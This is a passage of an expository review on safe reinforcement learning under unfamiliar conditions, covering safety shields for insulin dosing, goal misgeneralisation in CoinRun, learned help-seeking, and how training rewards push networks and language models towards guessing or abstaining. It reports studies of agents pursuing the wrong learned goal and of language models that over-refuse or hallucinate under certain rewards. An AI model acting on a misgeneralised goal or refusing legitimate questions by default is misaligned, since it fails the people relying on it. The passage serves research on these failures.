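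Kwon and colleagues used one patient per group, the smallest possible training set, to represent a setting where patient data are scarce. We therefore can't tell from the results how quickly the gap would close with ten patients or a hundred.

### Shields for unfamiliar patients

A dose of insulin keeps lowering glucose long after the injection, so withholding further doses isn't a complete fallback. An agent that waits for a low reading may act too late, like the car that brakes 30 metres from the wall. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a shield that forecasts glucose over the next two hours.

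The forecast comes from a neural network with several components, each of which predicts how glucose might change. The network weights the components to fit the patient's recent readings, so it can adapt to someone new without retraining. At each step the shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses and pairs each with every available meal size. It then penalises any combination that the network predicts will take glucose too low or too high. The shield's low-glucose threshold is 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit, to allow for forecast errors. If glucose is already below 60, the shield skips the forecast, strongly favours a carbohydrate snack and discourages insulin.

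The penalty lowers an action's score without ruling the action out. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a 90% probability and a safe one 10%. A penalty of 5 divides the odds of the dangerous dose by about 148, so the policy chooses it less than 6% of the time. If the dangerous dose had started at 99.9%, the policy would still choose it 87% of the time after the same penalty. Kwon and colleagues picked a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 for each algorithm, and a penalty of 15 would reduce that 87% to 0.03%.

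They compared this with a rule-based shield that resembles the safety features of commercial insulin pumps. It forces a snack when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and blocks insulin when it is below 100 and falling. Above 250, the shield forces a correcting dose unless too much insulin is still active. The table shows what each shield did for two of the algorithms in patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
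|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The rule-based shield prevented more low-glucose events than the predictive one, so it would have ranked first in a test that counted only those events. But it caused so many high readings that the overall risk rose. The rules respond to the current reading and don't account for changes already under way. If a patient has just eaten and glucose is at 95 and still falling slightly, the rule blocks insulin that the patient will need within the hour. Once glucose passes 250, the forced correction can overshoot and cause a low, which triggers a snack that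 raises glucose again. The shield detects the danger, but its fallback doesn't work, and some of its interventions are unnecessary.

The predictive shield helped most in type 2 patients with a pump. PPO-Lagrangian gained 14.2 percentage points of time in range and CPO gained 13.5, reaching 95%. The better policies gained between 3 and 8 points in type 1 patients.

The predictive shield did little for PCPO, which was a bad policy to begin with. PCPO's time in range hardly changed in type 1 patients, and in type 2 patients without a pump, the crude rules helped it more than the forecasts did. Kwon and colleagues explain that the shield only adjusts the policy's own proposals. As they describe the procedure, it doesn't check doses that the policy ranked low, so if every checked dose looks dangerous, it can choose one whose effects it hasn't forecast. The shield also intervened in 17% of PCPO's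 decisions, compared with 28% to 34% for the other policies, so a low intervention rate doesn't show that the underlying policy is safe.

In type 2 patients without a pump, the shield made glucose more variable under three algorithms, although time in range improved. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue snacks, which make glucose jump. They also switch off the forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in that range made the shield recommend repeated snacks. This avoids needless fallbacks, but it leaves decisions to the policy even when some readings in that range are already too low.

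They prove that if there is at least a 95% chance, say, that the network overestimates glucose by no more than the margin, then any dose that passes the check has at least that chance of keeping glucose above 70 over the forecast period. This condition is hard to meet. When they tested how well the network adapts to unseen patients, its average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and it exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. The shield can still help in those groups, because a rough forecast is better than none, but the proof gives little assurance there. The network also learned from 15 days of simulated data for each age group. If those data included the test patients, the shield had an advantage the policies lacked.

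A shield carries over more easily when it can calculate the danger from known physics. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave several simulated vehicles a learned policy that chooses short-range destinations and a hand-designed controller that drives to them. The controller keeps each vehicle at least a safety radius plus a braking distance from its nearest neighbours, and recalculates that distance at every step from the closing speed. After training with three vehicles and three obstacles, the system remained almost perfectly safe with up to 21 of either. Only the choice of destinations had to generalise, since the distance calculation is the same in any layout. New brakes or a faulty sensor would be a much harder test, because the calculation relies on known braking performance and accurate sensor readings.

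### Lava in unfamiliar levels

In an older experiment, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the size of the training set. They trained agents on small grids, each containing a goal and one square of lava, and tested them on grids with the same elements in new positions. Reaching the goal earned 1, entering the lava earned −1, and running out of time earned 0. Under those rewards, an agent that expects to enter the lava more often than it reaches the goal does better by wandering until time runs out.

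The agents' caution didn't reliably carry over to new conditions. Even agents that performed perfectly in training never solved all the new grids, and when they failed they often walked into the lava. This happened even after training on 1,000 grids. The reward favoured caution and the agents had already met lava many times, so the most likely explanation is that they failed to recognise the danger in a new arrangement.

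Two additions reduced these deaths. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates of each action's value. In one example, an agent using a single network would have walked into the lava, but the average of all nine was highest for another direction. The other was a *blocker*, a classifier trained on recorded accidents to predict which actions lead straight into lava. If it rejected the agent's preferred action, the agent tried the next best, and the run ended if it rejected every action. With more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker solved fewer new grids than agents without one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was rejecting safe moves, which would mean the agents were falling back unnecessarily.

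Kenton and colleagues then tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. With between 10 and 200 training levels, combining five agents by majority vote or by averaging didn't significantly reduce falls into lava in new levels. They suggest that the result differed from the grid's because CoinRun has a longer delay between cause and effect. On the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava, whereas in CoinRun it can be a jump that the character can't correct in mid-air.

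The reward may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues regarded running out of time as an acceptable failure, but in CoinRun the agent lost 5 points for it, the same as for touching lava. Unlike on the grids, an agent unsure of a jump therefore had nothing to gain by staying put, so the two results don't directly compare how well caution generalises.

The five agents' disagreement was still useful as a warning. Kenton and colleagues combined the average and the spread of the agents' value estimates into a score for predicting a fall. After training on ten levels, including the spread improved predictions one step ahead, but it helped less over longer periods. If the character is already in the air, an alarm one step before the lava comes too late for a human or any other fallback to help.

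### When the agent has learned the wrong goal

An agent can also handle a new level skilfully while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and it happens when the goal an agent learns matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level. An agent trained there learns to run to the right, and if the coin is somewhere else, it jumps over the coin and continues to the wall.

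*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if situations that separate it from the intended goal are rare enough. Suppose an agent is meant to reach a coin, and the coin is away from the wall in only one of 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, and training seldom gets closer to the optimum than that. The paper proposes minimising the agent's greatest expected shortfall from the best possible reward, instead of maximising its average reward. Always running to the wall then scores very badly, because it earns no reward in that one level. This remedy works only if training can choose levels where the coin is away from the wall, since the two goals are otherwise indistinguishable.

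Safety constraints can have the same problem. A robot that has always met people on the left side of a corridor may learn to keep right, which protects people only while they stay on the left.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could make up for a wrongly learned goal. They trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, acted as the expert. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its action for that step.

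The first set of triggers made the agent ask for help when it was uncertain what to do, for example when its most probable action had an unusually low probability. Help at these moments always improved the results, even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and asked most often at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Missing a coin is harmless, but a robot that asked for help this late could already have hit someone.

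Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, a separate network that scores how much an input differs from the training data. They applied it either to the image of the game or to the agent's *internal representation* of it, meaning the numbers in the last layer before the agent network's output. The detector did better with the internal representation. The agent then asked for help throughout the level, but they found no link between its requests and the coin's appearance. Asking at random did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the uncertainty triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, before the agent has made its mistake.

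To find out what was missing, two further policies for asking were trained on the test levels themselves. The one that received the image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the expert could guide the jump. In training, the coin had always been next to the wall, so the agent could earn full reward by tracking the wall alone. Its network apparently carried no usable information about the coin, and a trigger that relies on an agent's internal representation can't respond to features missing from it.

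### Learning when to hand over

Later work has tested whether these findings hold outside CoinRun. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should yield control to an expert and when to take it back. Their 19 environments included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms. During training, the agent had no access to the expert or the test tasks.

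No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the agent's uncertainty significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in ten, so the ranking in CoinRun doesn't hold generally. Danesh and colleagues also trained handover policies directly on the test tasks to estimate what was achievable. Most other methods fell well short of these policies, particularly in the video games and robot tasks. In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies did better with the agent's raw observations than with only its internal features. This supports the explanation from CoinRun, because an agent trained only to do its task doesn't necessarily represent the information needed to recognize when it is likely to fail.

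A designer who has never seen the test conditions also has to decide how readily the agent should ask for help. To simulate the handover, Danesh and colleagues train a deliberately weak agent on only a few of the training tasks and use the fully trained agent as the expert. They then choose the trigger setting that works best for that pair. Methods tuned this way took first place in 14 environments. The simulation is realistic only if the weak agent performs about as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will in deployment, so the designer needs a rough idea of how severe the shift will be.

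Theory suggests why no trigger works best in every environment. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe for a whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step. They prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The exception, as in the later proof about mentors, is when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. In practice, then, a trigger works only if the new situation resembles what the agent already knows in some way, which varies between environments.

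Training an agent to ask for help works better than measuring its uncertainty after the fact, at least in some settings. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training a language-model agent with a reward for each useful question to a human. Training only on database tasks also made the agent better at asking on software engineering tasks, and vice versa. *HiL-Bench* takes this as evidence of a general ability to detect uncertainty that the agent can't resolve alone. However, the two kinds of task are similar, since both involve code and give the agent the same tool for asking. The questions also concern missing information, and an agent that is good at noticing gaps in its instructions may still be poor at noticing hazards.

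*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) addressed needless requests for help. An exploring robot learned from records of earlier missions, including whether a supervisor's intervention had helped. In live missions with people, the trained robot sent fewer unnecessary alerts and explored more efficiently. It also gave novice supervisors more support without making experts perform worse. This trigger depends on whether help is likely to be useful, which differs from whether the robot is uncertain, because a robot may be very unsure where no supervisor could do better.

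### A danger zone without its barrier

These agents all faced new surroundings or new tasks. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) kept the surroundings the same and removed the enforcement. In the simulation, a point moves around a flat area to reach a goal. A circular danger zone of radius 0.4 lies in the centre, with an inner core of radius 0.2. The start and the goal are always outside the zone, but the direct path between them often crosses it.

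Zhang and colleagues' agent learns without a reward function. A network estimates the probability that each action will lead to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the agent aims for one place and ends up at another, training treats its actions as good for reaching the second place. It also lowers their estimates for reaching the first, unless the agent ended up close to it. To teach the constraint, they train the network to estimate zero for any action that would enter the danger zone, whatever the goal.

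They combined the zero targets with two kinds of barrier. One replaced an unsafe action with the best safe alternative, and the other kept the agent where it was. They trained agents with each barrier, with and without the zero targets, and with the zero targets alone. For the test, they switched off the barriers and zero targets and ran 5,000 trips in each setting.

Almost all versions of the agent still reached the goal accurately and stayed out of the core. Two older methods that learn only by imitating their own trips also entered the core less often after training with a shield that replaced their actions, although they reached their goals less accurately. So an agent can learn some avoidance from such a shield. Some of the reward-based methods stayed out of the core only because they stayed far from the goal. Zhang and colleagues note that their results do not formally guarantee safety.

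Removing a barrier, however, is a much milder shift than a new environment. The danger zone stayed in the same place, the starts and goals came from the same areas, and the agent moved in the same way. When an agent was trained with the zero targets alone, nothing had interfered with its movements, so the test environment was identical to the training environment. When an agent was trained with a barrier, the environment differed only if it tried to enter the zone, so an agent that had learned to go round would never encounter the difference. In the diabetes study, by contrast, a new patient could respond differently to even the first dose.

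The danger-zone agent could also rely on memory. It observed only its own coordinates, and the zone never moved, so it could learn which coordinates to avoid without detecting the danger itself. If Zhang and colleagues had moved the zone without retraining the agent, it would presumably have gone around the centre, where the zone used to be, and straight through the new location.

### A constraint or a convenient route

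In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner of a square to the top-right corner by way of the top-left, then return by way of the bottom-right. It learned to do this more reliably than agents trained with two reward-based methods. However, the policy as they define it chooses each action from only the current position and the goal, so its choices can't depend on whether the agent has already visited the required corner. The agent learned two routes that comply with the rule. If it were moved from the start to a point just short of the goal, it would presumably finish the trip without going back to the corner it had missed.

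To tell whether an agent has learned a constraint, we need to test it in situations where the constraint would lead to different behaviour from whatever else it is likely to have learned instead. Suppose an agent can see a danger zone marked in red and has learned to avoid it in training. The table lists three things it might have learned and the behaviour we would expect from each.

| Test | It avoids red areas | It avoids certain coordinates | It follows familiar routes |
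|---|---|---|---|
| Move the red area onto a familiar route | Goes round it | Drives through it | Drives through it |
| Remove the red area | Takes the direct path | Still makes the detour | Still makes the detour |
| Start the agent at an unfamiliar point beside the old red area | Goes round it | Goes round it | May cut across it |

Moving the red area tests whether the agent misses danger, and removing it tests whether the agent falls back needlessly. Neither test is enough alone, because an agent that avoids every unfamiliar object would pass when the area moves, and one that has learned nothing about danger would pass when it disappears. The third test resembles the midway switch in the stove experiment.

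As with dead-end tasks, the tests need an unconstrained agent for comparison. If that agent enters the red area on only 5% of runs in the new layout, a constrained agent whose trained caution has no effect there still has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation.

The number of different layouts tested matters more than the number of runs. If an agent made 5,000 trips on one map without entering the core, we could say with 95% confidence that its violation rate on that map is below about 0.06%, but we would know almost nothing about its rate on other maps. At the same confidence level, an agent that passes on 20 randomly chosen new maps could still fail on as many as 14% of such maps, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 maps without a failure. By this standard, testing nine new patients per group is enough to reveal a large gap but not to establish that a shield has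 closed it.

A high score can be misleading even on new layouts. In the CoinRun experiment, the policy that asked for help near ledges scored far higher than the ordinary triggers, even though its requests didn't depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues discovered this only by comparing how often it asked with the coin in view and out of view. Changing only the relevant feature in this way gives better evidence than a high average score.

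The danger-zone agent never had to give up, because there was always a path around the circle. If the zone stretched from wall to wall, the zero targets would discourage the agent from crossing but would not teach it to stop. It would still take the action with the highest estimated chance of success, so it might move back and forth along the edge indefinitely, or cross the zone if its estimates were slightly wrong at an unfamiliar point.

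## Do neural networks become cautious by default on unfamiliar inputs?

A trained network produces an output for any input, including one unlike anything in its training data. If that output were usually cautious, an agent would have a fallback for unfamiliar conditions without anyone having to design one. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that their networks' outputs tended to move towards one fixed answer as images and texts became less familiar. Whether that answer is cautious depends on how the designer set up training.

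### The best answer without looking

Suppose a network predicts people's ages from photographs, and the ages in its training data average 33. If it couldn't see the photograph and its penalty were the square of its error, its best strategy would be to answer 33 every time. Kang and colleagues call this the *optimal constant solution*:

f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the correct answer to example i, and the loss L is the penalty for answering f when the correct answer is yᵢ. The input doesn't appear in the formula.

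The constant solution for squared error is the average label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for networks that output a probability for each class, it is each class's share of the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats, the constant solution gives "cat" a probability of 70%. The Gaussian negative log-likelihood trains a network to output both an estimate and a margin of uncertainty. Its constant solution is the average label with a margin as wide as the spread of all the labels, so a network that drifts towards it outputs a wider margin.

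### Eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, covering all three losses, and tested them on altered or unfamiliar inputs. These included sketches of objects instead of photographs, blurred pictures of faces, and skin images from patients in another country. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text model was a small transformer that read product reviews.

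The unfamiliarity of each test set was measured with a discriminator, a simple classifier trained to tell the test set apart from the training data. The score is the average probability the discriminator gives that the test inputs come from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the discriminator separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the constant solution, fairly consistently across losses and types of network.

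The score can be high even when the change makes the task no harder. If a network trained on cars of every colour, the discriminator could distinguish a test set of only red cars from the training data, but the red cars would pose no new problem for the network. The result for product reviews also needs some caution, because Kang and colleagues made the shift larger by keeping only test reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the constant solution.

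### Why the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies the signals it receives by trained weights and usually adds constants called *biases*. Suppose the last layer of the age network computes 33 + 2h, where h is the signal from the layers before it. A clear photograph of a 63-year-old might give h = 15 and an output of 63. If blurring the photograph badly reduces h to 1, the output falls to 35. The output for a badly blurred photograph of a child would also be close to 33.

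Kang and colleagues found this pattern when they rotated handwritten digits and added noise to photographs. The signals in the later layers became weaker as the inputs became less familiar. They think this happens because the weights respond mainly to a few patterns that are common in the training data, and unfamiliar inputs contain less of them. When they calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, the biases alone gave roughly the constant solution.

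They also proved a theorem about a simpler kind of network, which sorts inputs of limited size into two classes. It uses ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. It is deeper and wider than it needs to be to fit the data, and it trains by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Each layer of such a network responds almost entirely to a single pattern, so an input that lacks this pattern at any layer produces a weak output. The theorem doesn't prove that unfamiliar inputs lack the pattern, which remains a hypothesis. A separate result shows that if the last layer has a bias, that bias depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The bias therefore approximates the constant solution only if those examples have a similar mix of classes to the whole dataset.

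### Inputs that make the signal stronger

Unfamiliar inputs can also strengthen the signal. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a classifier, its outputs were further from the constant solution than on ordinary digits. In the age experiment, blurring moved predictions towards the constant solution, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

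Networks with only a few inputs can behave quite differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3. The cautious default here would be the constant solution, which is about 3, the average of x² over that range. At x = 200, one network returned about 1,100, which is about 36 times smaller than the correct answer of 40,000 but about 370 times larger than the constant solution. Networks with sigmoid units, whose signals have a maximum, did level off, but at about 20 on one side of the range and 23 on the other, well above the constant solution.

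Rocha and colleagues argue that outputs revert to the constant solution when something limits their size, such as conversion to probabilities or normalisation layers. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar fading in networks without it. The difference matters for agents because many controllers have few inputs. The insulin policies in the diabetes study received 14 numbers, whereas a camera image contains thousands.

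### When the default is to abstain

Kang and colleagues used the constant solution to make an image classifier abstain. The classifier either chose one of ten equally common classes or abstained, and it earned +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward for each choice, and the classifier took the one with the highest predicted reward.

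A blind guess is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As an image becomes less familiar, the predicted reward for every class should move towards −3.5 while the prediction for abstaining stays near 0, so the agent abstains. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a blind guess earns 0.1 on average, and the agent guesses by default.

| Share of the most common class | Reward for a wrong class | Average reward for always choosing that class | Default |
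|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | −3.5 | Abstain |
| 10% | −0.1 | 0.01 | Guess |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1 | Guess |
| 90% | −4 | 0.5 | Choose the common class |

With ten equally common classes, the default becomes cautious when the penalty for a wrong answer rises above 1/9, or about 0.11. This is the reward threshold for falling back, calculated for an agent that can't see its input. The last row shows that even a large penalty doesn't produce a cautious default if one answer is usually right in training.

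Kang and colleagues compared this reward-predicting agent with an ordinary classifier trained by cross-entropy. Abstaining is never the correct class in the training data, so the classifier's constant solution gives abstaining no probability. On four datasets, the agent abstained more often as images became less familiar, while the classifier almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, so a test on those alone would not have revealed the difference.

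The designer can also add caution through the rule that turns outputs into actions. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 80%, so an ordinary classifier could abstain whenever its highest probability is below that threshold. Kang and colleagues used such a rule to estimate the best achievable result, but they first adjusted the probabilities using the unfamiliar test data, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

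### Language models

Because a language model has already learned a great deal before a developer fine-tunes it for a task, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed a different default in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. During fine-tuning, the model can't work out the answers to questions beyond its knowledge, so it learns the best blind guess for them and later uses that guess for other unfamiliar questions.

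One experiment tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one version, the correct answer was B for half of the unfamiliar training questions and C for the other half. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the correct letter. As questions became less familiar, its probabilities approached 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was correct.

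They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four letters has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. When abstaining also earned −3, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained. This is probably the clearest later support for the hypothesis, because only the reward for abstaining changed.

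Other training experiments fit the same arithmetic. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two reward schemes. When "I don't know" earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model stopped abstaining and answered 63.3% of questions wrongly, averaged over four sets of factual questions. When "I don't know" earned 0, the model abstained on nearly half of the questions and answered 20.5% wrongly, while its share of correct answers fell only from 36.7% to 31.0%. However, *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain on everything, like the maze agent that always went to the safe square.

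The training questions matter as well as the reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on maths problems that all had answers. Afterwards, the models refused at most 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable test sets, and usually almost none. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and refusing them earned a reward, one model's refusals rose from 0% to 75% on unanswerable maths and from 1% to 70% on unanswerable factual questions. The smallest model barely improved on unanswerable maths. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by up to 10 percentage points on one competition and by 5 or less on the other tests. In one example from the paper, the model works out which fact is missing before it refuses. That refusal depends on recognising a particular flaw, so these results are weaker evidence for caution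 as an automatic default.

Some language models also have internal signals that link refusal to unfamiliarity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default, and other signals that suppress this circuit when the subject is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that strengthening or weakening similar signals could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, because the familiar name suppresses the refusal.

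### When the default action is to drive on

For a robot, the constant solution may be dangerous. If a delivery robot learns to copy a human driver who goes forward 95% of the time and stops 5% of the time, the constant solution gives "forward" a probability of 95%. A robot that always takes the most probable action would then never stop. Training with squared error can be worse, because the constant solution is then the average action. If half of the recorded drivers steer left around a pillar and half steer right, the average is to drive straight into it.

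Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier road example, a robot that ignored its cameras would cross by default unless the penalty for a violation was above 9. Even with a larger penalty, the robot's default would depend on the risk on the training roads, and an unfamiliar road may be much more dangerous.

A learned safety check can have the same weakness. If 1% of the actions in its training data led to a violation, its constant solution is to predict a 1% risk. A shield that falls back on this prediction, and blocks only actions with a predicted risk above 5%, would approve every unfamiliar action. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found the equivalent problem in reward models, which score another model's answers. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. They reversed this by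 collecting training answers from the same underlying model, whose answers to unfamiliar questions were mostly wrong. On summaries of film and book plots, 80% of the statements from language models trained with the corrected scores were true, compared with 54% for the standard reward model.

### A robot arm shown a cat

Kang and colleagues left multi-step decisions for later research. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm whose policy generates a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers, guided by camera images. The robot learned to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. When the researchers added unfamiliar objects, changed the lighting or replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or dog, the robot replayed one of its training movements almost exactly, rather than stopping or producing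 an average of them.

This only partly fits the hypothesis. A policy of this kind that ignored its cameras would ideally produce all 30 movements equally often, but this one kept returning to one or two. The animal pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view, so the wrist camera may still have provided familiar information. He et al. also caution that their dataset was small and that a policy trained on far more demonstrations might behave differently.

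One alternative finds the most similar training image and repeats the movement paired with it. If no image is similar enough, it hands control to a separate fallback. With a strict threshold, it flagged all seven altered scenes as unfamiliar. With a looser one, it flagged two and chose the correct movement in the other five, where the strict version would have fallen back needlessly. This fallback works because the designer chose both the threshold and the action.

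### Many steps and new rules

A robot that waits has to decide again a moment later, unlike a classifier, which has finished its task once it abstains. If an unfamiliar scene gives the robot a 90% chance of waiting at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it has an 88% chance of moving at least once in 20 decisions. That movement may make matters worse. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) explains that a wrong action in a new state can take a robot trained by imitation further from its training data and lead to larger errors. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to camera images the robot has never seen. Drifting towards a constant command doesn't correct such errors, because the command no longer depends on where the robot is.

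The default also can't help when the scene is familiar and only the constraint is new. Kang and colleagues assume that the inputs change while the correct answer to each input stays the same. If a building manager closes a corridor that the robot has used every day, the correct action changes, but the camera images are still familiar and the signals inside the network stay strong. Nothing in the images would make the robot less certain about driving on. Goal misgeneralisation can be equally hard to detect, since an agent may pursue the wrong goal in a familiar level.

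## Robots that must stop partway through a task

A robot that stops partway through a task may still be holding something above a table or blocking a corridor, so experiments have to record what it does next as well as whether it reached the goal.

### Freezing in a crowd

The freezing robot problem, in which a planner classifies every path through a crowd as unsafe, goes back at least to *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010). The robot may then stand still, or it may make needless evasive movements, which can be more dangerous. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes a cafeteria run in which a robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

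When people walk shoulder to shoulder, a planner that treats their paths as fixed has to send the robot all the way around them. Trautman instead predicted the paths of the robot and the people together, assuming that they would make room for each other.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports on 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. The best planner that accounted for people's cooperation did about as well as human remote operators at densities close to 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that made the seemingly cautious assumption that nobody would make room for the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

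*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method meant to keep the robot out of situations where it would have to stop. The method predicts where pedestrians will go, marks the zone in which the robot might freeze, and steers the robot around it. This helps only if there is a way around, so a robot in a full corridor still needs a fallback.

### A second policy for recovery

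*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a recovery policy alongside the task policy. The task policy learns only from the reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk of violating a safety constraint. A third network, the *safety critic*, estimates that risk for each proposed action and triggers the recovery policy when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

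Unlike the provable fallbacks described earlier, this method doesn't need a model of how the robot moves. The critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded violations before the task policy starts practising. For the navigation tasks, the researchers made these recordings by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle.

The critic gives less weight to violations further in the future, which limits how early the recovery policy can take over. In the experiment on a real robot, the discount was 0.55 per step and the threshold for recovery was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.55⁵, just over 0.05, and triggers recovery, but one that is six steps away scores only 0.028. With these settings, a robot that needed ten steps to stop would start braking too late.

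After the recovery policy steps in, the task policy trains on the outcome as if its own proposal had caused it. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that its proposal moves the robot backwards. In tests on a block-lifting task, the robot rarely succeeded without this relabelling. Like a shield, the recovery policy has to stay on after training.

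Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five constrained or penalised algorithms in six simulated settings. In one, a gripper had to lift a red block out from among others without toppling any. They scored each algorithm by dividing its successes by its constraint violations, after adding 1 to both counts. Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method.

This score is flawed because a robot that never moved would get 1, while a robot with 100 successes and 200 violations would get about 0.5. The separate counts of successes and violations are better evidence. On the block task, the better of two versions of Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations, but when a second arm moved through the workspace, that version succeeded less often than the best competing method.

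The real robot was a da Vinci surgical arm, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Its only view of the workspace came from an overhead camera. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method on this task, over three training runs of each.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred.

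| Setting | Violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|
| Lifting a block (simulated) | 95–98% |
| Maze, position known (simulated) | 83–86% |
| Maze, camera images only (simulated) | 58–72% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm (simulated) | 27–55% |
| Surgical arm (real) | 0% |

The ranges cover the two versions of the recovery policy. In the simulated block task, the robot nearly always detected the danger but couldn't escape it, or detected it too late. On the real surgical arm, it missed the danger every time. A better recovery policy would help with the block task but not with the arm, which needed a better critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the critic's alarm could summon a human supervisor. That would work only if the supervisor could respond within the few steps of warning the critic provides.

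*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) used a memory instead of a recovery policy. The system stored each action that brought a simulated robot out of danger. When the robot later reached a similar dangerous state, it repeated the stored action that had earned the most reward. Adding the memory to PPO-Lagrangian cut failures during training by about 86% when a robot arm had to push a tall block without toppling it. It made no difference when a robot hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, presumably because a pen that has started to slip is hard to save.

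### Teaching a robot to hold
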